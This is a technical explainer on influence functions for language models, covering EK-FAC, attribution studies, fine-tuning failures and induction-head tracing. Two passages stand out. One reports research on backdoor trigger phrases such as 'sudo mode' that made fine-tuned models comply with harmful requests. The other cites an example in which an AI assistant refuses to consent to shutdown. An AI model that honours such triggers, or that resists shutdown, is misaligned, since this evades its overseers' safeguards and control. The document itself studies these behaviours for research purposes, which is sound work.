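They began by replacing the Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, G + λI. The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, but developers usually stop before that, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or it may have negative curvature in some directions. The Gauss-Newton matrix treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs:

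G = average of Jᵀ H_out J,

where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and H_out contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. G never has negative curvature, and adding a small positive number λ to its diagonal guarantees an inverse.

This replacement also changes what the formula estimates. It now estimates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2022. The PBRF describes how the model's final weights would change if they were adjusted to lower the loss on z while staying close to their current values and keeping the predictions on the training data nearly the same. It therefore describes a small adjustment to a finished model rather than the result of training a new one from scratch.

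Next, they treated each layer separately by setting to zero every entry of G that links weights in different layers. G then splits into one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

A block is still far too large, so the next approximation, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), splits it into two small matrices. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's input activations, a, and the gradient at the layer's output, s. K-FAC assumes that these vary independently, which gives

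G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = average of a aᵀ and S = average of s sᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so the computer only has to invert the two small matrices. If V is a gradient arranged in the shape of the layer's weights, the corrected version is S⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

The last step corrects the eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are its principal directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. K-FAC computes each eigenvalue by multiplying an eigenvalue of A by one of S, which is often inaccurate because inputs and gradients do not vary independently. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one. In a transformer, a sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and EK-FAC measures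 the full sum, so the scale is right even when the tokens' gradients are related.

The table shows how many numbers each version needs for a tiny layer and for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the earlier example.

| | 4 inputs, 3 outputs | 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the layer | 12 | 16.8 million |
| Full curvature block | 144 | 281 trillion |
| K-FAC | 25 | 33.6 million |
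| EK-FAC | 37 | 50.3 million |

At four bytes per number, the full block for the larger layer would take up about 1,100 terabytes, while EK-FAC takes up 0.2 gigabytes. EK-FAC stores more numbers per weight when a layer has many more outputs than inputs, reaching 5.25 when there are four times as many. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues saved more memory by splitting A and S into two blocks each.

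Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much accuracy is lost at each step in approximating the Hessian. They used small networks that classify handwritten digits, and retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data to find the true effects. More accurate curvature generally gave more accurate influence scores, with the exact Hessian at or near the top and K-FAC at the bottom. In an eight-layer network, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 72 per cent of the accuracy lost between the exact Hessian and K-FAC after 10 epochs of training, and 5 per cent after 1,000. The curvature that Gauss-Newton leaves out shrinks as the model's errors on its training data shrink.

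Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, argue that EK-FAC's error depends only on how well it estimates the eigenvalues. But their derivation assumes that EK-FAC already has the right eigenvectors, and Hong and colleagues found that its eigenvectors match the true ones less closely in deeper networks.

### Searching millions of training sequences

Earlier work had mostly used an iterative method called LiSSA, which can need thousands of steps per query, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient. With EK-FAC, the compute-heavy step is fitting the curvature, which is done once per model. Each query then requires computing (G + λI)⁻¹∇f once and taking its dot product with the gradient of every candidate sequence.

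Computing those candidate gradients became the new bottleneck. Covering the whole pre-training corpus would take as much compute as pre-training, and a simple implementation would repeat the work for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation.

One was to filter the candidates with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the 10,000 best matches for each query. This takes little compute, but it misses sequences that influence the model without sharing the query's words.

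The other, query batching, computes each candidate's gradient once and compares it with many queries while it is in memory. This requires holding all the query gradients in memory at once, and each is as large as the MLP weights it covers. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed each layer's query gradient to a rank-32 approximation, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, that is 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The compressed gradients gave almost the same scores, and hundreds of them fit in memory. For most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences this way, only a fraction of the corpus.

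### How they checked the estimates

Grosse and colleagues studied four pre-trained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Retraining any of them without a given sequence would have taken far too much compute, so they compared their estimates with the PBRF instead. They could compute the PBRF accurately on small regression and image-classification tasks, and they approximated it with many optimisation steps for the 810-million-parameter language model. They did not run this check on the three larger models.

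In each test, they scored 500 training examples and measured the correlation with the PBRF. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, with a small fraction of the computation when there were several queries. Both did better than a plain dot product of gradients, which leaves out the curvature. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of the top 50 sequences retrieved by EK-FAC contained relevant keywords, compared with 10 of the top 50 for the dot product.

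The check supports the curvature approximation, but it doesn't establish that the PBRF predicts what training would do. Grosse and colleagues left that question open, and later retraining tests on fine-tuned models gave some poor results.

### Which sequences were influential

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of total positive influence, depending on the query. But in the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence had an influence above 1 on any of the eight queries the team analysed in detail, and values above 0.1 were rare. At an influence of 1, one extra copy of the sequence would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. The larger model seems to have learned these completions from many sequences.

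The most extreme scores roughly followed a power law, so very large values were rare but much more common than in a bell curve. For three queries, the fitted power law had an infinite standard deviation. If fine-tuning data behave similarly, a forecast based on a small random sample could miss a few very influential examples.

In larger models, the influential sequences were related to the query more by meaning than by wording. One query was a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. An influential sequence for the smallest model came from a legal dispute about the clips that secured a lift, while the top sequences for the largest model contained worked mathematical problems. Another query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. The smallest model's influential sequences shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", while the largest model's included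 science fiction about a computer pleading with its crew. When two queries were translated into Korean and Turkish, the English sequences that had influenced the originals had almost no effect on the translations in the smallest model, but their effect grew with model size.

Scoring a dataset on a small model to save money and applying the results to a large one is therefore risky, because the two models might learn different things from the same example.

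Grosse and colleagues also found that influence depended heavily on word order. They invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored various sentences as possible training data for it. Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had high influence, even when the wording varied. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and removing the office from the sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone.

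Translation showed the same effect. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, an influential text with the English before the Mandarin scored 0.116. Swapping the two languages lowered the score to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. So two datasets with the same facts in a different order could have quite different effects. Grosse and colleagues caution that full training might generalise across word orders in ways that a local estimate misses.

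Some top sequences got nearly all of their influence from a handful of tokens. These sequences often looked irrelevant to the query, and the team usually left them out of the examples they presented. They did not know whether such scores were errors or real effects. A forecast that adds up the influence of a whole dataset would have to include these scores or justify removing them.

### Influence by layer

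Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, an influence score is a sum of one term per layer:

I_f(z) ≈ −Σ ∇f_layer · (G_layer + λI)⁻¹ ∇L_layer.

Grosse and colleagues averaged these terms over the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries. In the 52-billion-parameter model, influence was spread almost evenly across the lower, middle and upper layers. Individual queries had clearer patterns. Influence on simple facts and memorised quotations was concentrated in the upper layers, and influence on mathematics, code and translation in the middle layers. When the team counted only the middle third of the layers, the top sequences tended to be related to the query by theme. When they counted only the lower or upper third, the top sequences tended to share words with the query.

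This breakdown was a first link between training data and a model's internal parts. It estimates where in the model an example would change the weights in ways that affect a given answer. Neither a list of influential documents nor a circuit diagram can provide that estimate.

The breakdown by layer doesn't identify a circuit, however. The calculation covered only the MLP layers and held the attention weights fixed, so attention heads could not receive any influence, whatever their role. The breakdown also leaves out connections between layers, which are part of what defines a circuit. And a layer's share of influence differs from its causal effect on the answer. If a layer is essential to an answer but already does its job so well that small changes to its weights hardly matter, patching its activations would have a large effect, while its influence would be close to zero.

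The result also depends on the choice of f. Grosse and colleagues used the probability of an answer, which several mechanisms may affect. To measure influence on a single attention head, researchers can replace that probability with a score for the head and include the attention weights in the calculation, as later work on induction heads did.

### Cost and accuracy in later work

Computing influence functions takes considerably fewer computing resources than it did in 2023. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC on Qwen models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs. On the same hardware, the software library based on Grosse and colleagues' method ran out of memory at 7 billion parameters. On the largest model, the new software processed 5.6 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long. At that rate, scoring 10,000 fine-tuning examples would take about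 half an hour, and scanning 10 million sequences about three weeks.

The saving comes partly from better engineering and partly from compressing each of the two vectors in the gradient to 64 dimensions. Compression can reduce accuracy. In a separate test on the open model OLMo-3-7B, the compressed version's correlation with the true effects was 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the full version.

That test used actual retraining. Liu and colleagues trained three models on 512 short passages from Wikipedia for 16 steps, then repeated the training 50 times with a different passage missing each time. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 64 other passages:

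| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| MAGIC | 0.83 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the final model, whereas AdamW-influence and MAGIC follow each example's effect through the actual sequence of training steps, including the optimiser's behaviour. On OLMo-3-7B, AdamW-influence was about 20 times faster than uncompressed EK-FAC, taking 170 seconds compared with 3,444. But a team can't use it to forecast, because the training has to happen first.

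Even these correlations were measured under favourable conditions. The runs were short, the learning rate was low, and each repeat started from the same weights and used the data in the same order. In practice, chance differences between runs would add noise. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluated several influence methods on small models, notes that these methods are sensitive to this kind of randomness.

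*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids computing the curvature by drawing random samples of weights. On the largest Pythia models it tested, this was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for 400 training sequences and 18 queries. EK-FAC looks worse in such a small job because it needs a large fixed amount of computation, which is worthwhile only when computing many scores. The comparison at this scale also covered only computing requirements, since retraining to check accuracy would have taken too much compute.

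### Using the formula before training

Grosse and colleagues took every input to the formula from a model that had finished pre-training: the weights, the gradients of the query and of each candidate sequence, and the curvature. The candidates don't have to come from the training data. The sentences about Astrobia did not, so their scores were predictions of what would happen if someone added them, but nobody tested those predictions by training the model on the sentences.

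To forecast the effect of fine-tuning, a team would evaluate everything at the base model. It would replace f with the strength of a mechanism, m, and add up the scores of all N examples in the new dataset:

Δm ≈ −∇m · (G + λI)⁻¹ · (1/N) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ_base).

The sum is more informative at the base model than it would be after training. At an exact minimum, the gradients of all the training examples cancel, so their influences on any quantity add up to zero. Scores computed there can rank the examples, but they can't give the net effect of the dataset. At the base model, the gradients of new data generally don't cancel, and their sum pushes the weights away from their starting point.

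The team also has to choose which data to use for the curvature. If G comes from the pre-training data, the formula estimates how the model would change if it had to keep its old predictions nearly intact, which ordinary fine-tuning does not require. If G comes from the fine-tuning data, the formula gives a single large step towards the weights that fit those data best. Neither version includes the learning rate or the number of steps, which both affect how far a real run moves the weights. The damping λ can partly stand in for them. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, a damping of 1/(ηt) roughly approximates t steps at learning rate η, but there is no equally simple rule for Adam.

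The approximations are also likely to be less accurate at the starting weights. Hong and colleagues found that the Gauss-Newton matrix reduced accuracy the most early in training, when the model still fitted its data poorly. A base model may be in a similar position with a new dataset, although their evidence comes from very small networks. Adding up separate scores, all computed at the starting weights, also leaves out any interactions between examples. *Under the Influence* found that such interactions mattered considerably, even for phenomena the researchers had chosen because they seemed to depend on specific examples.

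Mechanisms with several parts are harder still. Grosse and colleagues point out that the Gauss-Newton matrix can't represent learning that needs several weight matrices to change together, such as the formation of induction heads. Correcting for curvature also doesn't help in the earlier example of two heads that both start at zero, because the correction multiplies a gradient that is zero.

Another reason Grosse and colleagues expected fine-tuning to be harder to analyse than pre-training is that a large model has far more weights than a small dataset can determine. Many different settings of the weights would fit the data equally well, and which one a run reaches depends on the optimiser and on what the model learned in pre-training. Two of these settings could produce the same answers on the fine-tuning data through different mechanisms, and the influence formula has no term for the optimiser's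 effect on which one a run reaches.

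## Fine-tuning experiments in which influence estimates failed

Grosse and colleagues compared their influence estimates with the PBRF, a small adjustment to a finished model, and left open whether the estimates also predict the results of training. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested influence functions directly on fine-tuned language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings and gave three reasons. Their results are a warning to anyone hoping to forecast from a dataset, although only some of the reasons apply to forecasting.

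### Searching for the examples behind a behaviour

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on small datasets where they believed they knew which examples mattered. For each test prompt, they checked whether the training examples that each influence method scored highest came from the expected group.

They compared three gradient-based methods with a baseline, RepSim. The simplest gradient-based method takes the dot product of two gradients, without correcting for curvature. LiSSA approximates the curvature correction iteratively, and DataInf uses a shortcut formula that suits LoRA. RepSim does not use the loss. It ranks training examples by how closely their final-layer activations resemble those of the test prompt.

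In one task, the team mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless instructions. In another, the expected group was the training examples in the same class as the test prompt. The classes were five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence, or ten types of arithmetic problem. The last task used backdoor phrases, such as "sudo mode", that made the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often, in per cent, the top-scoring example in Llama2-7B came from the expected group.

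| Task | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, one phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
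| Backdoor, five phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

When 8 per cent of the data were harmful, the dot product was right only 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a random choice. Noise alone would not produce a score that low. A few harmless examples probably had such large gradients that they outranked the harmful ones for nearly every prompt. Training may have made this worse, because examples that the model has already learned have small gradients. The failure might be milder for a forecaster, who would compute the gradients at the base model, where the harmful answers are still improbable.

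On Mistral-7B with 8 per cent harmful data, RepSim's top choice was right 96 per cent of the time, but its top 20 contained only 16 per cent of the harmful examples.

### Retraining tests and the linear datamodeling score

These scores measure whether a method finds the examples that the researchers expected to matter. That expectation was sound for the harmful data, because Llama2 complied with only 0.48 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, but with about 90 per cent after fine-tuning on the mixture. The expectation is less secure for the emotion labels, since a "joyful" example could affect how the model labels a sad sentence. *Under the Influence*, which checked influence scores by retraining small models, found that influential examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property in question. A test based on matching classes also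 favours RepSim, because RepSim scores examples by similarity.

A retraining test avoids this assumption. The researcher removes, adds or reweights the data a method selects, then trains again and measures the result. Li and colleagues ran a limited version, fine-tuning new models on the examples each method had selected. Models trained on RepSim's selections did better on emotions and sentence transformations, while all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This suggests that RepSim selected more useful data, but it doesn't test the sizes of the influence scores.

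Leave-one-out retraining, which removes a single example, is the most direct test and often the noisiest. Suppose chance differences between runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an example changes the outcome by 0.001. A team would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it to make the effect twice its standard error. Removing 100 such examples together, with a combined effect of 0.1, would take about eight runs of each kind, so researchers often remove groups. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) trained 270 models of 67 million parameters with different groups of sentences removed from the training data, but cautions that even this check does not show that influence scores predict the size of the effect.

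The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests many groups at once. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, all the same size, trains a model on each subset S, and measures an outcome f(S). The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores τᵢ:

g(S) = Σ τᵢ, over the examples i in S.

The LDS is the rank correlation between g(S) and f(S), usually averaged over many test queries. Suppose a method gives examples A, B, C and D the scores 4, 2, 1 and −2, and the researcher trains on every pair:

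| Pair | Predicted sum | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 0.9 |
| A, C | 5 | 0.7 |
| B, C | 3 | 0.4 |
| A, D | 2 | 0.5 |
| B, D | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, D | −1 | 0.2 |

The two rankings differ by only two swaps of neighbours, so the LDS is 0.89. If every score were 3 lower, the pairs would keep the same order and the LDS would still be 0.89, but the total for the whole dataset would fall from 5 to −7. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still wrongly predict whether a dataset will strengthen or weaken a mechanism.

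### Errors in the curvature, and models that have not converged

Li and colleagues first blame the inverse Hessian. They argue that a LoRA model's Hessian has low rank, so (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, with an error of about ‖H‖/λ². The correction would then only rescale the gradient dot product.

A low-rank Hessian isn't enough to justify replacing the inverse of the damped Hessian with I/λ, because the derivation also requires the curvature to be smaller than the damping. With λ = 0.1, the correct multiplier in a direction of curvature 10 is 1/10.1, or about 0.1, while I/λ gives 10. A low-rank Hessian has few directions with such high curvature, but the gradients of the training examples tend to lie in them.

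The team's choice of approximations may explain more. They ran LiSSA for ten iterations, but Zhu and Cangelosi say it usually needs hundreds or thousands. Starting from the plain gradient, ten iterations can shrink the steepest direction by a factor of at most 11 relative to the flattest. DataInf replaces the inverse of the average curvature with the average of the inverses. Suppose one example in ten has a curvature of 10 in some direction, the others have none, and the damping is 0.1. The correct multiplier is then 0.91, but DataInf's is 9.0, close to the uncorrected value of 10.

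Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, which did moderately well in Liu and colleagues' later retraining test. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reported some success with another solver, conjugate gradient. Using influence to filter out noisy examples produced better reward models, which score answers for use in training. So this explanation is mainly a reason to doubt particular approximations.

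The second explanation is that fine-tuning may not have converged. The classical formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is hard to verify for a fine-tuned language model. When the team repeated the test at successive checkpoints, the gradient-based methods gave erratic results, while RepSim's were steady. This problem matters less for a forecast from the base model, because such a forecast does not require convergence on the new data.

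### Weight changes that do not track behaviour

The explanation that Li and colleagues consider most fundamental is that a change in the weights may not reflect a change in behaviour. They measured how far fine-tuning moved Llama2's weights:

| Models compared | Distance between weights | Difference in compliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original and harmless data | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Original and harmful data | 0.13 | 90.71 |
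| Original and mixed data | 0.11 | 90.24 |
| Harmless and harmful data | 0.18 | 90.47 |
| Harmful and mixed data | 0.16 | 0.47 |

Harmless and harmful data moved the weights equally far, with very different results. But an influence function multiplies the weight change by the gradient of the outcome, so its estimate depends on the direction of the change as well as the distance. The table suggests that the directions differed greatly, because if two models each move 0.13 from the same point and end up 0.18 apart, they moved almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.04. A linear estimate could easily give one change a large effect on compliance and the other almost none.

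The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. The models trained on harmful and on mixed data behaved alike, but the same calculation gives a cosine of only about 0.12 between their weight changes. These figures are rough because the distances vary by 0.01 to 0.02, and chance differences between the runs may explain some of the gap. Still, very different weight changes apparently led to similar behaviour.

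This is probably a bigger problem for forecasting mechanisms than for forecasting behaviour. Models that give the same answers may use different mechanisms, so a forecast that is wrong about the weights can still be right about the behaviour but is less likely to be right about the mechanisms. Li and colleagues did not compare the circuits of their harmful and mixed models, so their data don't show whether those models used different mechanisms.

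Mechanisms could be easier to forecast than compliance in one respect, because a head's attention score or a feature's activation usually changes more gradually, which suits a linear estimate better. Compliance is a yes-or-no measure, so it can jump when the probability of a refusal falls only slightly. But the team also found that the weights kept changing after validation performance had levelled off, so a mechanism might keep changing after the behaviour has settled.

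### Earlier failures in deep networks

Researchers working on image models had already found that influence estimates agreed poorly with the results of retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, removed influential training images one at a time and trained each network a little further. On handwritten digits, using the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.87 for a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the small network's correlation fell to 0.35. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, correlations were below 0.15 for both of the test images they used.

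The retraining results were themselves unreliable at that scale. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more epochs without removing any training images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. One is the warm-start gap, the difference between training again from the original starting weights and continuing from the finished model. The two can reach different solutions, and an influence function only describes small changes to the finished model. Another is the proximity gap, which comes from damping, equivalent to a penalty for moving away from the current weights. A third is the non-convergence gap,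 which arises because a model that hasn't finished training would keep changing with more training even with no data removed.

The other two are errors in the ordinary sense. Linearisation error comes from replacing the true response with a straight line, and solver error from approximating the inverse curvature. Bae and colleagues measured all five as distances between the networks' outputs. The table gives their figures for a two-layer transformer and what would happen to each part in a forecast from a base model.

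| Source of disagreement | Distance | In a fine-tuning forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | 57.9 | Mostly disappears, because fine-tuning starts from the base weights |
| Proximity gap | 30.8 | Remains unless the damping suits the length of the run |
| Non-convergence gap | 61.7 | Becomes part of what the team wants to predict |
| Linearisation error | 5.0 | Likely to grow, because the whole dataset is new |
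| Solver error | 3.3 | Remains |

The gaps are much larger than the errors, so Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, which differs from the result of leave-one-out retraining. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the estimates' correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF and from −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. Each correlation was computed from only 20 removed examples, so values as high as 0.4 could occur even if the true correlation were zero.

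The PBRF is useful for finding mislabelled data. In one test, checking the 20 per cent of examples with the highest PBRF scores uncovered over 80 per cent of the wrong labels. But an influence estimate's high correlation with the PBRF is only limited evidence that it can predict where an actual training run will end up, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Linearisation error was small when one example was removed but rose sharply as more were removed, and a fine-tuning forecast has to cover thousands of examples.

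### Adding up thousands of influences

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether summing the influences of individual training examples predicts the effect of removing them as a group. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best solution, on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples. Many groups were made up of similar examples, so that removing them would change the model substantially. Predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small.

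Fitting an average shows why. Five measurements of 0 and five of 20 have a mean of 10. The formula predicts that removing one of the 20s will lower the mean by 1, so removing all five should lower it by 5, but the mean actually falls by 10, to 0. The formula assumes that the remaining data constrain the estimate as strongly as the full dataset did, although half of the data is gone.

Koh and colleagues point out that the error is in the opposite direction when data is added. If nine measurements have a mean of 10 and a researcher adds nine measurements of 20, the predicted rise in the mean, found by summing the influences, is 10, but the true rise is 5. If the researcher instead adds 90 measurements of 20, the predicted rise is 100 and the true rise is 9.1. A sum of influences could therefore greatly overestimate the effect of a large fine-tuning dataset.

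This error is fairly easy to reduce. If the curvature includes the new measurements, the calculation gives exactly 5 in the first case and 9.1 in the second. Koh and colleagues found that a similar correction, the one-step Newton approximation, was very accurate for most of their groups. Applying it to 1,700 groups takes a lot of computation because each group needs its own inverse, but a team forecasting the effect of one dataset needs only one inverse.

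The ranking of groups can fail too. For k copies of one example, Koh and colleagues derived

Newton estimate = influence / (1 − kc),

where c is the share of the curvature in that example's direction that a single copy supplies. Suppose two groups both have a summed influence of 1. If the first supplies 10 per cent of the curvature in its direction and the second 90 per cent, removing them has effects of about 1.1 and 10. The sum is therefore least reliable for a group that is the model's main source of data on something. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial cases in which the predicted and Newton-estimated effects had opposite signs.

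The rankings were more accurate on real data than this theory could guarantee. When each group consisted of the sentence pairs that one crowdworker had written for a language dataset, the rank correlation was 0.77 to 0.86. The number of pairs a worker had written did not predict their influence. Koh and colleagues left open whether any of this holds for neural networks.

A linear forecast for a mechanism can also be too high when data is added, because each example has less effect once the model has learned from similar ones. In the earlier example of two heads that depend on each other, the forecast was too low. Both errors can happen in the same run, so a team can't correct the forecast with a fixed multiplier.

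### When fine-tuning stays close to linear

If gradients barely changed during fine-tuning, a team could calculate the whole run from the base model. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, call this kernel behaviour and define it by two conditions. At each step, the change in the output has to be close to its gradient multiplied by the weight change (linearisation), and that gradient has to stay close to its value before training (fixed features). A step of plain gradient descent on a training input xₜ then changes the output on any other input x by

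Δf(x) ≈ −η χₜ K(x, xₜ), where K(x, xₜ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xₜ).

K is the neural tangent kernel, which the team can compute from the base model. The factor χₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on xₜ, and it shrinks as the model learns that example. So the output doesn't change at a constant rate, even in this regime. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, ten steps close 65 per cent of the original gap, whereas extending the first step in a straight line would predict 100 per cent.

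Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks phrased as blanks to fill in, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. The kernel calculation matched ordinary fine-tuning reasonably well on 12 tasks, and 8 of these consistently met their criteria for kernel behaviour. With 16 examples per class, the kernel calculation scored 88.3 per cent on a film-review task, where fine-tuning scored 89.0, but only 56.0 per cent on classifying questions by type, where fine-tuning scored 80.3. The criteria were generous, since a task passed the linearisation test if the linear model recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

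In Malladi and colleagues' theory, kernel behaviour can arise when the base model is already decent at the task as the prompt presents it, because the weights then need to change little. In their experiments, on tasks where the kernel came within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning when a prompt was used, the gap grew to as much as 16 points without one. On a news-classification task the kernel calculation worked, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. They suspect that the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too high.

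A team could also make its run more predictable by adding a penalty for moving away from the base weights, though too strong a penalty hurts performance on the task. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how far a run with this penalty can depart from its linear approximation, assuming a squared loss. One term grows with the square of the base model's error, so the guarantee is weakest for tasks that the base model does badly.

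In the idealised version of this regime, which applies to extremely wide networks, very many tiny adjustments change the output while the internal features stay almost the same. The closer a real run comes to this ideal, the less its internal features change, and the less there is to predict about them. If fine-tuning gives a head a new role, the gradients that pass through that head will probably change too, which violates the condition that features stay fixed. Success at predicting outputs in this regime is therefore weak evidence that the same calculation can predict a large change in a circuit.

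### Methods that follow the training run

Several newer methods improve accuracy by following the training run instead of assuming that it reached a minimum. Let wᵢ be the weight on example i, and let δₜ be the derivative of the model's weights at step t with respect to wᵢ. For plain gradient descent,

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) δₜ − η∇Lᵢ(θₜ).

The last term is the example's direct effect at this step, and the first term carries forward its earlier effects. Calculating this over a whole run is called unrolled differentiation. It requires the gradient and curvature at every step, so someone has to train the model first.

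SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the computation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. Zhu and Cangelosi describe it as more accurate than ordinary influence functions when many solutions fit the data, when the optimiser affects which one the model reaches, or when training has several stages. Fine-tuning often meets all three conditions. But SOURCE relies on checkpoints saved during the run, which a forecaster doesn't have.

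A forecaster could treat the whole run as one segment and use the base model's curvature throughout. In a direction with curvature h, T steps would then multiply the example's gradient by

−(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ) / h.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the size of this multiplier is close to 1 in a flat direction, 0.63 where the curvature is 1, and 0.10 where it is 10. Unlike the standard influence formula, this version includes the learning rate and the length of the run. But it omits the checkpoints that SOURCE uses to adjust to changes during training, so SOURCE's accuracy does not show how well this version would work.

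MAGIC (2025) calculates the derivative exactly by working backwards through the complete training run, a calculation known as a metagradient. In Liu and colleagues' test on GPT-2, MAGIC scored 0.83 and EK-FAC scored 0.66. The gap gives a rough idea of how much information the training run contains. It may understate what a forecaster would lose, because EK-FAC had the final weights in that test and a forecaster would not.

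Bayesian influence functions (2025) don't need the training run. They replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over nearby weights, in which settings with a lower training loss are more likely. Giving example i slightly more weight shifts this distribution, and the average of f changes at the rate

−Cov(f(θ), Lᵢ(θ)).

If f tends to be high where the loss on the example is low, the covariance is negative and giving the example more weight raises f. When the loss is close to quadratic and the distribution is narrow, this reduces to the ordinary formula with the inverse Hessian. The researcher estimates the covariance by sampling model weights.

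A team could use this method before fine-tuning by sampling around the base weights. But the samples would cover only the region near those weights, and a long fine-tuning run may end outside it. The speed-up over EK-FAC described earlier does not show how accurate a forecast made this way would be.

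## Tracing and steering the data that build induction heads

To trace a mechanism with influence functions, researchers need a number that measures it. They already have one for induction heads, the attention heads that copy repeated sequences. In 2026, two research groups used it to test whether they could find the training data that build these heads, and then change the data to speed up or hold back the heads' development.

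### How induction heads copy, and how researchers score them

If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, with each word a single token, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token that came just before, so the position of "Lovelace" holds a record of "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the position with the matching record and copies the token there.

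The prefix-matching score from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measures whether a head attends to the right place. The researcher gives the model s random tokens followed by the same tokens again, so that copying is the only way to predict the second half. If A(q, k) is the share of attention that the head gives to position k when the model is at position q, then

score = (1 / (s − 1)) Σ A(s + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1.

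In the sequence 7, 2, 9, 4, 7, 2, 9, s is 4. At position 5, the second 7, a perfect induction head attends to position 2, because the token there followed the first 7. From positions 6 and 7, it attends to positions 3 and 4 respectively. If a head's attention from these three positions to their targets is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its score is 0.6.

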